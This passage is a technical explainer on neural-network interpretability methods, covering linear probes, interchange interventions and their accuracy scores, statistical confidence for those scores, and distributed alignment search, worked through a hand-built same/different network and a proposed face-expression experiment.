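If a linear probe passes all these controls and never makes a mistake, later layers could read sameness with a single weighted sum, but they may not do so. Geiger, Lu and colleagues give an example of a tiny network that adds three numbers, i, j and k. Its hidden units compute i + j, i + j + k, and k, but the output copies the second unit and gives the other two a weight of zero. A probe can read i + j perfectly from the first unit, but changing that unit would never change the output.

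They found a similar mismatch in BERT, a language model they trained to judge how two sentences are logically related. With probes, they could read the relation between two noun phrases from nearly every location they examined, but interventions showed that only a few of those locations used it. Correcting for selectivity did not remove the mismatch.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found the same mismatch in an image model they trained to count black shapes. In the final layers, a probe could read the total with more than 90 per cent accuracy from the patches containing the shapes. But when they replaced the activity in those patches with activity from a picture with a different total, the model's answer stayed the same.

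A trained network may also contain readable information that its task never required. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy in which a property had the same value in every training example, so it could not help the network, yet probes could still learn to predict it from the network's activity. To test for this with faces, one could train a second network on the same pictures to answer only whether the shapes match. If a probe read sameness of expression from the second network just as well, good probe accuracy in the original network would be weak evidence that the original had learnt to compare expressions for its task.

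### Why a failed probe does not prove absence

A linear probe can also miss information that the network uses. Suppose one unit holds the signed difference x₃ − x₄. It is 0 for both matching pairs, 1 for a smile followed by a frown, and −1 for a frown followed by a smile. No single cut-off separates 0 from both 1 and −1, so the probe reaches at most 75 per cent accuracy. The next layer can still recover sameness by ignoring the sign. A probe may also fail because it was trained on too few examples or read the wrong patches.

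Huang and Chang found a case of this kind in the middle layers of their counting model. Probes on the patches containing shapes recovered the total poorly, but replacing the activity of one such patch could change the answer from one to two. They tried only 20 pairs of pictures. They also probed only for the exact total, so the patches may have carried some intermediate result instead.

### Choosing layers and directions

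Probes are still useful for deciding where to intervene, because they take little compute. The network processes each picture once, and the experimenter can save every layer during that run. An interchange intervention requires a new run for each combination of base, source and site. Geiger, Lu and colleagues ran 154 sets of interventions on BERT, covering 14 variables and 11 layers. Each set took 1.15 hours on average, for a total of about 177 hours.

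For faces, the experimenter can sensibly begin at the first layer where the probe clearly exceeds both 75 per cent and its score on the untrained network. The layer with the highest accuracy may be too late, because in the image models that Lepori and colleagues studied, the probe stayed accurate in layers where interventions no longer worked. The experimenter should also try a few earlier layers, in case the probe missed something there.

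The probe's weights, w, also give a candidate direction for sameness. Moving the activity along w raises the probe's "same" score, and the experimenter can test whether it also changes the network's answer. But a unit can have a large weight without carrying sameness. Suppose one unit's activation is sameness plus the brightness of the picture, and another's is brightness alone. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, so it gives the second unit as large a weight as the first, even though the second contains nothing about expressions.

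*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a language model with a probe for truth. The researchers split the model's activity into 16,384 features and ranked them by alignment with the probe and, separately, by influence on the model's true-or-false answer. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both changed 13 per cent of answers, compared with 6 per cent for 16 that ranked highly only for alignment and 1 per cent for 16 random ones. Alignment with the probe identified influential features better than chance, but missed most of the 100 most influential ones.

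If moving the activity along w has no effect, sameness may still depend on several directions in the same layer. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) recommends testing a larger subspace next. A single direction was enough in one of the two models it compares, but in the other, intervening on sixteen directions together had no selective effect, even though the probe had found the information there.

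## Swap hidden activity between inputs and score the answers

An interchange intervention can show whether the network uses the information that a probe reads. The following procedure tests the hypothesis that the site holds B2 (whether the expressions match).

1. Run the network on the source and save the activity at the site.
2. Run the network on the base. When the computation reaches the site, overwrite the activity there with the saved activity and let everything after it compute as usual.
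3. Record the network's answer.
4. Make the same change in the high-level model: work out B2 for the source, put that value into the base's run, and read off C.
5. Compare the two answers.

The swap succeeds if the network's answer equals C, even when C is the wrong answer for the base picture.

A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that one site holds the sum of the first two. The base input is 1, 3, 5 and the source input is 4, 5, 6. If the hypothesis is right, copying the site's activity from the source to the base should change the answer to 14, which is the source's 4 + 5 plus the base's third number, 5. If the network didn't use the site, the answer would stay at the base's 9, and if the site held the final sum, the answer would be the source's 15. The network is unlikely to output 14 by accident if the hypothesis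 is wrong. When the only possible answers are yes and no, accidental agreement is common, so the score needs more careful interpretation.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps that succeed. For n pairs of a base b and a source s,

IIA = (1/n) Σ 1[N(bᵢ, sᵢ) = H(bᵢ, sᵢ)].

N(b, s) is the network's answer to the base with the source's activity at the site, and H(b, s) is the high-level model's answer to the base with the source's B2. The bracket is 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't. For a site that supposedly holds B2, H(b, s) is yes when B1 of the base equals B2 of the source.

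Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, define IIA more generally as an expected value over a probability distribution of swaps, so the same site can have different scores depending on which pairs are chosen. They point out that if every input serves as its own source, IIA is ordinary accuracy. These self-swaps are a useful check on the code, because they should leave every activation unchanged.

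The Stanford AI Lab notes that a network can have perfect ordinary accuracy but imperfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Such a network solves the task, but not in the way the high-level model and the chosen site would imply.

### The hand-built network in full

The network that Geiger, Harding and Icard built by hand is small enough for a reader to check every swap on paper. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output, Y. Three weight matrices, W₁, W₂ and W₃, connect these layers. The table shows the weights in the sum that each unit computes, where k₁ to k₄ are the units of the second hidden layer.

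| Matrix | Unit | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| W₁ | h₁ | x₁ − x₂ |
| W₁ | h₂ | x₂ − x₁ |
| W₁ | h₃ | x₃ − x₄ |
| W₁ | h₄ | x₄ − x₃ |
| W₂ | k₁ | h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ |
| W₂ | k₂ | h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂ |
| W₂ | k₃ | h₁ + h₂ |
| W₂ | k₄ | h₃ + h₄ |
| W₃ | Y | k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄ |

Every unit, including the output, replaces a negative sum with zero. The network's answer is yes if Y is 0 and no if Y is positive.

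The units h₁ and h₂ compare the shapes in the same way as h₃ and h₄ compare the expressions. Let p = h₁ + h₂ and q = h₃ + h₄. With inputs of 0 and 1, p is 0 if the shapes match and 1 if they differ, and q does the same for the expressions. The second hidden layer computes max(0, p − q), max(0, q − p), p and q. The first two of these add up to |p − q|, so the output is

Y = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99(p + q)).

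If both pairs match, p = q = 0 and Y = 0. If neither pair matches, the sum is 0 − 1.98, which the output unit replaces with 0. If only one pair matches, Y = 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. These are the right answers for all sixteen inputs.

The minus signs in W₃ are a correction. A text version of the paper gives the last two weights as +0.99, perhaps because the signs were lost in conversion. With +0.99, Y is 1.98 when both pairs differ, so the network wrongly answers no on four of the sixteen inputs. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues describe a larger network of the same design and give its output as

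||a − b| − |c − d|| − (1 − ε)|a − b| − (1 − ε)|c − d|,

which confirms the minus signs, with ε = 0.01. Their rule for reading the output seems to be reversed, since it treats a positive value as "true" although the value is positive when only one pair matches. The calculations below therefore use the rule from Geiger, Harding and Icard.

With inputs of 0 and 1, the network would work without the last two weights, because |p − q| alone is zero exactly when the answer is yes. Those weights matter in the larger network, where each item is a pair of arbitrary numbers and two mismatched pairs can differ by different amounts. The subtraction still gives the right answer there as long as neither difference is 199 or more times the other.

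### Two swaps worked by hand

The base input is (1, 1, 1, 1), which stands for two diamonds and two smiles. All four first-layer activations are 0, so Y = 0 and the answer is yes. The source input is (1, 1, 1, 0), which has the same shapes but a smile and a frown. Running the network on the source gives h₃ = 1 and h₄ = 0.

Copying these two activations into the base's run makes q = 1 and leaves p = 0. The output becomes 0.01, so the answer is no. In the high-level model, B1 stays at 1 and B2 becomes 0, so C is also no, and the swap succeeds.

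However, this swap would have succeeded even if the site had held the final answer, because the source's answer was also no. A better source is (1, 0, 1, 0), a diamond and a square with a smile and a frown. Both pairs differ, so the network answers yes to this source, as it does to the base. But the source supplies the same h₃ and h₄ as before, so the answer after the swap is no, as the high-level model predicts. If the site had held the final answer, the answer after the swap would have been yes.

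### How the score can flatter a site

Suppose the base and the source both show two diamonds. Each has four possible combinations of expressions, which makes sixteen swaps. The answer should change in eight of them, four that put a mismatch into a matching base and four that put a match into a mismatched base.

Swapping h₃ and h₄ together replaces the base's value of q with the source's. The network then treats the faces as matching if and only if the source's faces match, so all sixteen swaps succeed.

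If we swap only h₃, the network gets h₃ from the source and h₄ from the base, and treats the faces as matching only if both are 0. Since h₃ is 1 only for smile-frown and h₄ is 1 only for frown-smile, it treats them as matching unless the source is smile-frown or the base is frown-smile. The table compares the network's answers with the high-level model's predictions, and an asterisk marks each swap that should change the answer.

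| Base faces | Source: smile-smile | Source: frown-frown | Source: smile-frown | Source: frown-smile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| smile-smile | right | right | right* | wrong* |
| frown-frown | right | right | right* | wrong* |
| smile-frown | right* | right* | right | wrong |
| frown-smile | wrong* | wrong* | right | right |

Eleven of the sixteen swaps succeed, but only four of the eight that should change the answer. Swapping a site that the network never uses always leaves the base's answer in place, so it succeeds only on the eight swaps that should keep the answer the same.

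| Site | All 16 swaps | Answer should change | Answer should stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₃ and h₄ | 16/16 | 8/8 | 8/8 |
| h₃ alone | 11/16 | 4/8 | 7/8 |
| Unused site | 8/16 | 0/8 | 8/8 |

h₃ detects one of the two kinds of mismatch. Its score of 50 per cent where the answer should change reflects this better than its overall score of 69 per cent, which might suggest a fairly good sameness signal. An unused site scores 50 per cent overall despite having no effect.

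If c is the share of swaps that should change the answer, then

IIA = c × (score where it should change) + (1 − c) × (score where it should stay).

An unused site therefore scores 1 − c, which depends only on the choice of pairs. If each face's expression is drawn at random from six equally common ones, two faces match one time in six. The base and source then differ in B2 with probability 2 × 1/6 × 5/6, or 28 per cent, so an unused site scores 72 per cent. Experimenters should report both the overall IIA and the score on swaps that should change the answer, with the number of swaps included in each.

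Geiger, Lu and colleagues made a similar distinction in their experiments on BERT. They called a swap "successful" if the network and the causal model gave the same answer after it, and "impactful" if it changed the causal model's answer. Their success rates for individual locations count only impactful swaps.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues also looked for the largest set of inputs on which the hypothesis always held, meaning that every swap between two inputs in the set succeeded, whichever was the base and whichever the source. For h₃ alone, this set contains smile-smile, frown-frown and smile-frown. On these inputs h₃ is 1 exactly when the expressions differ, so it fails as a sameness signal only on frown-smile. A site the network doesn't use also has such a set, for instance smile-smile and frown-frown, but only because no swap within it should change the answer. To exclude such cases, they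 required every set to include at least one swap that changes the answer.

### Swaps that should leave the answer unchanged

An experiment with only swaps that should change the answer would also be misleading. If inserting activity from any other input reversed the network's answer, every such swap would succeed. Swaps that should leave the answer unchanged would reveal this problem, because they would all fail.

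Swaps also show which differences between inputs the site ignores. Swapping h₃ alone fails when the base shows a smile then a frown and the source shows a frown then a smile. Both pairs are mismatched, so B2 is 0 in both. But the swap changes h₃ from 1 to 0 while h₄ stays at 0, and the network then treats the faces as matching. So h₃ depends on the order of the expressions as well as on whether they differ.

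Four of the sixteen swaps test nothing, because the base and the source have identical expressions, so the swap replaces each activation with the same number. Without these four, the scores are 12/12 for both units, 7/12 for h₃ alone and 4/12 for an unused site. Swaps between identical expressions do provide a test when the inputs are photographs of different people.

### Choosing the bases and sources

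All sixteen swaps above used matching shapes in both base and source, so they don't distinguish a site that represents whether the expressions match from one that carries the network's final answer. Swapping the whole second hidden layer, like swapping any whole layer, makes the network give the source's answer. Because the source's shapes match, that answer is yes exactly when its expressions match, so the layer scores 16/16, including 8/8 on the swaps where the answer should change.

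Using every combination of shapes as well fixes the problem. Sixteen possible bases and sixteen possible sources make 256 pairs, of which 128 should change the answer. Swapping h₃ and h₄ together still succeeds every time. Swapping the second layer succeeds only when the shapes match in both the base and the source, or in neither. That happens in 128 of the 256 pairs, and in 64 of the 128 where the answer should change. Swapping h₃ alone succeeds in 176 of the 256 pairs, the same 69 per cent as before, because the shapes don't affect whether that swap succeeds.

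An average score can also hide the fact that a site changes the answer in only one direction. Suppose a site only pushes the answer towards no, and does so when the source's faces don't match. It scores 100 per cent if every base has matching shapes and matching faces and every source has mismatched faces. It always fails in the three other situations where the answer should change, so its balanced score is 25 per cent. The experimenter should therefore use equal numbers of pairs from each of the sixteen combinations of B1 and B2 in the base and source, and report the lowest of the sixteen scores as well as the average.

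Geiger, Lu and colleagues sampled 1,000 inputs that the network had answered correctly and tested all one million ordered pairs at each location. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs, so testing a random sample of pairs is more practical for larger sets or networks that take more compute to run.

### Swapping both results at once

B1 and B2 can also come from different sources. Under the high-level model, the answer should then be yes when B1 from the first source equals B2 from the second, regardless of the base input.

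The base input is two diamonds and two smiles, for which the answer is yes. Copying only h₁ and h₂ from an input with a diamond, a square and two smiles sets p to 1 and changes the answer to no. Copying only h₃ and h₄ from an input with two diamonds, a smile and a frown sets q to 1 and also changes the answer to no. With both changes, p = q = 1, Y is 0, and the answer is yes again. If each site only pushed the network towards no, making both changes would not restore the yes.

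Double swaps can also reveal whether information about the base reaches the answer without passing through either site. In the hand-built network, h₁ to h₄ make up the whole first layer, so replacing them all removes all information about the base. In a trained network, the two sites are usually only part of a layer. If different bases still lead to different answers after both swaps, something outside the sites carries information about the base.

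The sixteen inputs allow 16³ = 4,096 double swaps. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues use three shapes instead of two, which gives 81 inputs, 6,561 single swaps for each of the two variables, and 531,441 double swaps. They provide code that checks whether their hand-built network agrees with the high-level model on all of these swaps. Agreement on the single swaps for B1 and B2 would not guarantee agreement on the double swaps, because the later layers could respond differently when both sites change.

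### How certain is the score?

The scores for the hand-built network are exact because they cover every possible swap. For a trained network tested on photographs, the score is an estimate from a sample. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) treats the true score as an average over stated distributions of inputs and interventions, and calculates how far the sample's score may be from that average.

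If the experimenter fixes the number of swaps, n, in advance and draws them independently, a simple 95 per cent interval is the observed score plus or minus

√(ln 40 / 2n).

This is Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any score between 0 and 1. For 1,000 swaps it gives a margin of 4.3 percentage points either way, and a margin of one point requires 18,445 swaps. Since each swap either succeeds or fails, an exact binomial interval can also be used and is often much narrower. If all of 200 swaps succeed, Hoeffding's lower limit is 90.4 per cent and the exact binomial one is 98.2 per cent. A subscore's interval depends on the number of swaps it is based on, so the score for swaps that should change the answer needs its own interval.

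These intervals aren't valid if the experimenter checks the score repeatedly and stops when it looks good. Asiaee recommends confidence sequences, intervals that remain valid however often the experimenter checks. The simplest version divides the permitted 5 per cent chance of error among all possible stopping points. After 1,000 swaps its margin is 9.5 points, more than twice the margin when the number of swaps is fixed in advance.

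A more efficient version uses an imaginary gambler for each possible value m of the true score. Each gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against m. After each swap, the money is multiplied by 1 + λ(x − m), where x is the swap's score and λ is a stake the gambler chooses before seeing x. If m is the true score, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5 per cent. The interval contains every m whose gambler has not yet reached 20 units.

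Asiaee compared the methods on a network that recognises handwritten digits. The explanation under test was a simplified version of the network that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. The betting method took 64 swaps to establish that the two versions agreed on at least 90 per cent of swaps, while the simpler sequence took 1,141.

**Comparing sites.** If an experimenter tries many sites and reports the best, chance will inflate the score. For example, if 100 sites each succeed on half of all swaps, the best will typically score about 68 per cent when each is tested on 50 independent swaps. One correction is to divide the permitted error rate by the number of sites, which widens the Hoeffding margin from 4.3 to 6.4 percentage points for 100 sites with 1,000 swaps each. Another is to choose the site with one set of pairs and score it with a new set.

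To compare two sites, the experimenter should test both on the same pairs and analyse the difference in score for each pair. In one comparison of two simplified networks, Asiaee estimated a difference of 3.3 points. The margin of error was 6.7 points with the Hoeffding method and 1.6 with the betting method, so only the betting method showed that one network was better.

**Looking for failures.** An experimenter who notices that swaps from frown-smile sources often fail may want to test more of them, but doing so changes the average score. In the sixteen-swap example, swapping h₃ alone succeeds in 1 of the 4 swaps with a frown-smile source and 10 of the 12 with other sources. If frown-smile makes up half the sources instead of a quarter, the expected score falls from 69 to 54 per cent. Asiaee corrects for this by weighting each result by its intended probability divided by its actual one.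 Frown-smile results then count half and the others one and a half times, which restores the expected score to 69 per cent. In the digit experiment, a sampling method of this kind needed 131 swaps where ordinary sampling needed 64, so Asiaee recommends it more for finding failures than for confirming a high score.

**Changing the distribution.** Even a narrow interval doesn't make up for a poor choice of swaps. Asiaee's simplified digit network matched the original on 99 per cent of swaps when each of the 256 units had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, but on only 69 per cent when the chance was 50 per cent. Each figure is correct for its own distribution of swaps. Asiaee also stresses that a narrow interval doesn't show that the explanation captures the network's causal structure.

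Suppose the face images show 20 people, each with one smile and one frown. If the base and source must together show four different people, there are 1,860,480 ordered combinations of base and source faces. Sampling thousands of them can give a very narrow interval for the score on those 20 people, but little information about how the score would vary with other people. To estimate that variation, the experimenter can repeatedly draw a random group from the 20, recompute the score each time, and report the spread, although 20 people is still a small sample.

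### Why deleting the activity reveals less

An older and simpler intervention is to delete the activity at a site, much as neuroscientists learn about a brain region from the effects of damage to it. Deletion usually means replacing the activations with zeros, their averages, or random noise. If performance falls, the site matters for the task. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues observe that such experiments test whether a network uses a concept but don't show how.

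In the hand-built network, replacing h₃ and h₄ with zeros reduces accuracy from 16/16 to 8/16, and so does zeroing h₁ and h₂ or the whole second layer. Swapping activity between inputs and scoring the answers against the predictions for B2 distinguishes these sites.

| Site | Accuracy after replacement with zeros | IIA for B2 | IIA where the answer should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ and h₂ | 8/16 | 128/256 | 64/128 |
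| h₃ and h₄ | 8/16 | 256/256 | 128/128 |
| Whole second layer | 8/16 | 128/256 | 64/128 |

The pattern of errors after deletion may offer a further clue, but it depends on the replacement value. Matching faces produce zeros in h₃ and h₄, so replacing both units with zero makes the network treat every pair of faces as matching. Replacing each unit with its average over the sixteen inputs, 0.25, makes q = 0.5. Y is then 0.005 when the shapes match and 0 when they differ, so the network treats every pair of faces as mismatched. Accuracy is 8/16 either way, but the errors fall on opposite inputs.

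No real pair of faces makes both units 0.25. An interchange intervention on the whole site avoids artificial states like this, because every inserted value comes from an actual run. Swapping only part of a site can still create such states. Putting h₃ from a smile-frown run into a frown-smile base makes both units 1, which no input does. The two activations are then equal, as they are for matching faces, but the network treats the faces as mismatched.

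Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues note that some researchers use "activation patching" to mean only interchange interventions, while others include deletion. Copying activity from a random source input can also serve as deletion if the experimenter checks only how often the network still gives the right answer for the base input. For h₃ and h₄, it does so in 128 of 256 runs, which shows only that the swaps disrupt the network. In all 256 runs, however, the network's output matches the high-level model's. A deletion that has no effect is also hard to interpret, because other parts of the network may compensate for the loss.

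## Search a trained network for the subspace that carries sameness

In the hand-built network, h₃ and h₄ deal only with the faces, so it is obvious which units to swap. In a trained network, one unit may respond to both the shapes and the faces, so swapping it partly changes both variables. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) points out that swapping whole units assumes each variable has its own units. A low score may mean only that this assumption is false.

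### Two variables mixed across two units

Geiger, Wu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a tiny network that answers yes when its two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are both 1. The high-level model has a variable V1 that copies x₁, a variable V2 that copies x₂, and an answer that is yes if both are 1. The network's two hidden units compute

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂  and  h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

where 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees. The network answers yes if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. The sum is 1.88 when both inputs are 1 and at most 1.28 otherwise, so the network is always right.

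We can test the hypothesis that h₁ holds V1 with the base input (0, 1) and the source input (1, 1). Copying V1 from the source gives the high-level model two 1s, so it outputs yes. In the network, h₁ takes the source's value of 0.60 while h₂ stays at the base's 0.94, so the sum is 1.54 and the output is no. Changing x₁ itself from 0 to 1 would also have added 0.34 to h₂, but the swap leaves h₂ at its base value.

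This is the only one of the sixteen possible swaps of h₁ that fails, so the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 94 per cent. Still, one failure is enough to show that h₁ is not exactly V1.

Now picture the two activations as a point on graph paper, with h₁ measured across and h₂ measured up. The hidden layer has turned the inputs by 20 degrees, and turning the point back by 20 degrees gives two new coordinates:

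y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂  and  y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂.

Substituting the formulas for h₁ and h₂ shows that y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = x₂. If the experimenter copies y₁ instead of h₁, the base's coordinates change from (0, 1) to (1, 1). Turning them forward again gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, so the network outputs yes. All sixteen swaps now succeed without any change to the network, which already carried the variables along directions that didn't line up with its units.

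### How distributed alignment search works

In a trained network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, finds the rotation by gradient descent, the same method of small adjustments used to train networks. For the task with two shapes and two faces, it works as follows.

1. Freeze the trained network, so that its weights can't change.
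2. Choose a hidden layer with n units, and a size k. The first k rotated coordinates will stand for B1 (whether the shapes match) and the next k for B2 (whether the expressions match). Any others belong to neither.
3. Start with a random rotation R, which is an n × n matrix.
4. Run the network on a base and on one or two sources, and apply R to the layer's activity in each run.
5. Overwrite the base's coordinates for B1, B2 or both with the sources' coordinates.
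6. Rotate the result back and let the later layers compute an answer.
7. Make the same swap in the high-level model and compare the answers.
8. Adjust R slightly to make the network's answer agree better, and repeat with other bases and sources.

When only B2 changes, the intervention replaces the base's activity h(b) with

h* = R⁻¹( R h(b) − K R h(b) + K R h(s) ).

Here h(s) is the source's activity, and K keeps the k coordinates for B2 and sets all others to zero. The formula takes the rotated base activity, removes its B2 coordinates, puts in the source's, and undoes the rotation. If k is 1, it simplifies to

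h* = h(b) + ( w·h(s) − w·h(b) ) w,

where w is a single direction of length 1 and w·h is the weighted sum of the activations along it.

The quantity that training reduces, called the loss, is

L(R) = −Σ log P(b, s, R).

P is the probability that the network gives to the high-level model's answer after the swap. A probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, 0.5 adds 0.69, and 0.1 adds 2.30. IIA can't guide the search because it only counts right answers, and a tiny change in R usually doesn't change the count.

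A rotation only changes the directions along which the experimenter divides the activity. Like a linear probe, it can't compare the two faces itself. But R is trained to reproduce the high-level model's answers, so DAS searches for what the hypothesis describes, and each new hypothesis requires a new search.

In the hand-built network, swapping along a direction works better than swapping a single unit. Let w give h₃ and h₄ equal weights of 1/√2 and all other units zero. Swapping along w copies the source's sum, h₃ + h₄, and keeps the base's difference, h₃ − h₄. The second layer uses only the sum, so all sixteen swaps with matching shapes succeed, compared with eleven for h₃ alone. One of these swaps puts a matching pair into a frown-smile base and sets h₃ to −0.5, a value the unit can never produce by itself. Researchers disagree about how far success through such states counts as evidence.

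### The hierarchical equality experiment

Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied DAS to networks that had three hidden layers of 16 or 32 units and already solved the task perfectly. Each of the four items in the task was a random list of numbers.

For each hypothesis, the researchers generated 640,000 examples of swaps to learn the rotation. When the hypothesis had two variables, they swapped one in some examples and both in others, taking the two values from different sources. Yes and no answers were equally common, so guessing would score 0.50.

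They compared DAS with two ways of swapping whole units. One, a brute-force search, gave each variable a block of neighbouring units and kept the best of the blocks it tried. The other started from the learned rotation and found the nearest whole-unit alignment by matching each rotated coordinate to the unit with the largest weight in it.

They also tested the two rival models described earlier. One computes only whether the first two items match (the left relation), and the other stores only the first item. The table gives the IIA in each layer. The ranges for DAS cover six combinations of layer width and subspace size.

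| Hypothesis | Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both relations | DAS | 0.88–1.00 | 0.51–0.67 | 0.49–0.53 |
| Both relations | Brute-force search | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Both relations | Nearest whole units | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Left relation | DAS | 0.85–0.99 | 0.54–0.65 | 0.50 |
| Left relation | Brute-force search | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Left relation | Nearest whole units | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
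| First item | DAS | 0.49–0.52 | 0.52–0.55 | 0.50–0.52 |
| First item | Brute-force search | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| First item | Nearest whole units | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

In the first layer, some subspaces represent the two relations (the second is B2 in our example) almost perfectly, and no set of whole units the researchers tried does nearly as well. The best score from swapping whole units was 0.73, so an experimenter who had tried only that might have concluded that the network had no sameness signal.

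The high scores for the left relation are consistent with the model with both relations, because a network that computes both must compute the left one and should pass both tests. The first-item model is a competing explanation, but it scores near chance in every layer. One or two dimensions could hardly carry a list of four numbers, but the eight-dimensional subspace scored no higher. The subspace for the left relation also did not split into parts that stored single items.

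These figures need some caution because each is the best of three searches from different random starts, and the researchers scored it on the same data they used to learn the rotation. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the result, because dividing a 16-unit layer into two eight-dimensional subspaces involves only 64 free parameters, and there were 640,000 examples. The published figures also combine swaps that should change the answer with swaps that should not, which makes the score of 0.88 harder to interpret but doesn't affect the score of 1.00.

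The brute-force score of 0.60 is a weak benchmark. The order of units in a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect a variable to occupy neighbouring units, and the score of 0.73 shows that a better choice of whole units existed. Testing every way to choose 16 units out of 32 would take about 600 million tests, or 19 years at the roughly one second per test that Geiger, Wu and colleagues measured.

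DAS can miss good solutions too. In the third layer it scored 0.50 for the left relation, while the brute-force search scored 0.57. DAS could also have selected whole units, so its best rotation must score at least as high as the best set of units of the same size on the same swaps. So either gradient descent missed a better rotation, or the two methods were scored on different swaps.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, repeated the experiment with ten random starts and a separate test set. Their networks also had three hidden layers of 16 units and were more than 99 per cent accurate. They chose units one at a time, which is a better search than sliding a block along the layer, but this still generally gave the worst results. Rotations did well early in the network and much worse in the third layer. These results make it unlikely that the main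 pattern came from scoring on the training data.

Anyone who knows some Python can run the experiment with Geiger's *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)*, a tutorial for pyvene, a code library for interventions on neural networks. The tutorial defines the high-level model, builds a network by hand and confirms that all 2,048 sampled swaps succeed when four first-layer units represent each relation. It then trains an ordinary network on about a million examples, drawn equally from the four kinds of input. This network reaches 97.9 per cent accuracy after one pass through the data and 99.6 per cent after three. To adapt the code to faces, one would mainly need to replace the random lists with photographs and redefine "equal" as "showing the same expression".

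### Choosing the layer and the size

The choice of layer matters more than anything else in the table above. Probe results suggest which layer to try first, as described earlier. If the layer is too late, the network may already have merged the two relations into the answer, in which case no subspace there can change one relation without changing the other.

That merging may explain the chance-level scores in the third layer, or the relations may still be there but no longer lie along straight directions. Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation with a flexible non-linear transformation and got nearly perfect scores in all three layers. These scores don't show which explanation is right, because the same kind of transformation scored over 80 per cent on networks that had never been trained.

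Geiger, Wu and colleagues also ran DAS on BERT, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They looked for one variable that recorded whether the sentences contained a negation and another that recorded how two words were related. The table shows the IIA for both variables together.

| Dimensions per variable | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
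| 128 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 256 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

An experimenter who tried only layer 7 would have rejected the hypothesis. The subspace's size mattered less than the layer, though in layer 11 the largest subspaces did worst. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) likewise reports stable results with 64, 128 and 256 dimensions in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on a task of adding three numbers.

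For a variable with only two values, it makes sense to start with one dimension and double the subspace's size until the score on new data stops rising. In the 16-unit equality network, one dimension per relation gave 0.88, two gave 0.97 and eight gave 1.00. The smallest subspace that reaches the plateau is the most informative, because a larger one has more room for other information, and when k equals n the swap replaces the whole layer.

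The two relations had eight dimensions each, so together they filled all 16 units. That may be acceptable for random lists of numbers, but photographs also produce activity that reflects hair, lighting and background. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) always includes a leftover subspace for activity that doesn't affect behaviour. In a face experiment, B1 and B2 should be small enough to leave room for one.

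Searching three layers with three subspace sizes and three random starts takes 27 runs. DAS took 502 seconds for one layer of the equality network, so all 27 would take nearly four hours. The highest-scoring subspace then needs testing on a fresh set of pairs, as when comparing sites.

### Keeping people and expressions for the test

An ordinary interchange intervention fits no parameters, so every swap is a fair test. DAS fits a subspace to its swaps and can overfit to chance details of a small set of photographs. Choosing a 64-dimensional subspace in a layer of 768 units involves about 45,000 free parameters, while all the swaps in the design described earlier draw on the same 40 photographs of 20 people.

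The experimenter therefore needs three sets of people. Ten people could be used to learn the rotation, five to choose the layer, the size and the best random start, and the last five to compute a single final score. If the base and the source together must show four different people, the group of ten gives 80,640 combinations of base and source faces, and each group of five gives 1,920. Repeating the whole procedure with different divisions of the 20 people would show how much the final score depends on who is in the last group.

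How much the final score proves depends on what was new in the test. A good score on new pairings of familiar photographs shows only that the rotation didn't just fit particular combinations. Testing on new people also checks whether the subspace works for faces it wasn't fitted to. New expressions are the hardest test. The experimenter can split six expressions as for the probe, using four to learn the rotation and two to score it. Success would mean that the direction for "same" found with, for example, smiles and frowns also works for fear and disgust. If the network can tell the new expressions apart, failure could mean that it keeps a separate signal for each expression.

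### Methods that choose the size or the site

Several later methods require less manual searching. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS to study the language model Alpaca. It gives each rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1. A coordinate with weight 0 keeps the base's value, one with weight 1 takes the source's, and one in between takes a mixture. Training adjusts the weights along with the rotation, so one search replaces a series of searches at different subspace sizes. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses a similar scheme that gradually forces the weights towards 0 or 1, until every coordinate is either in the subspace or out of it.

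*HyperDAS* (2025) trains a second network to pick both the subspace and the place in a language model's text where the intervention should happen. For each concept, this network produces a vector v, and the method reflects a fixed set of directions across the plane perpendicular to v. The reflected directions stay perpendicular to one another, so they still define a valid subspace, and different concepts get different subspaces.

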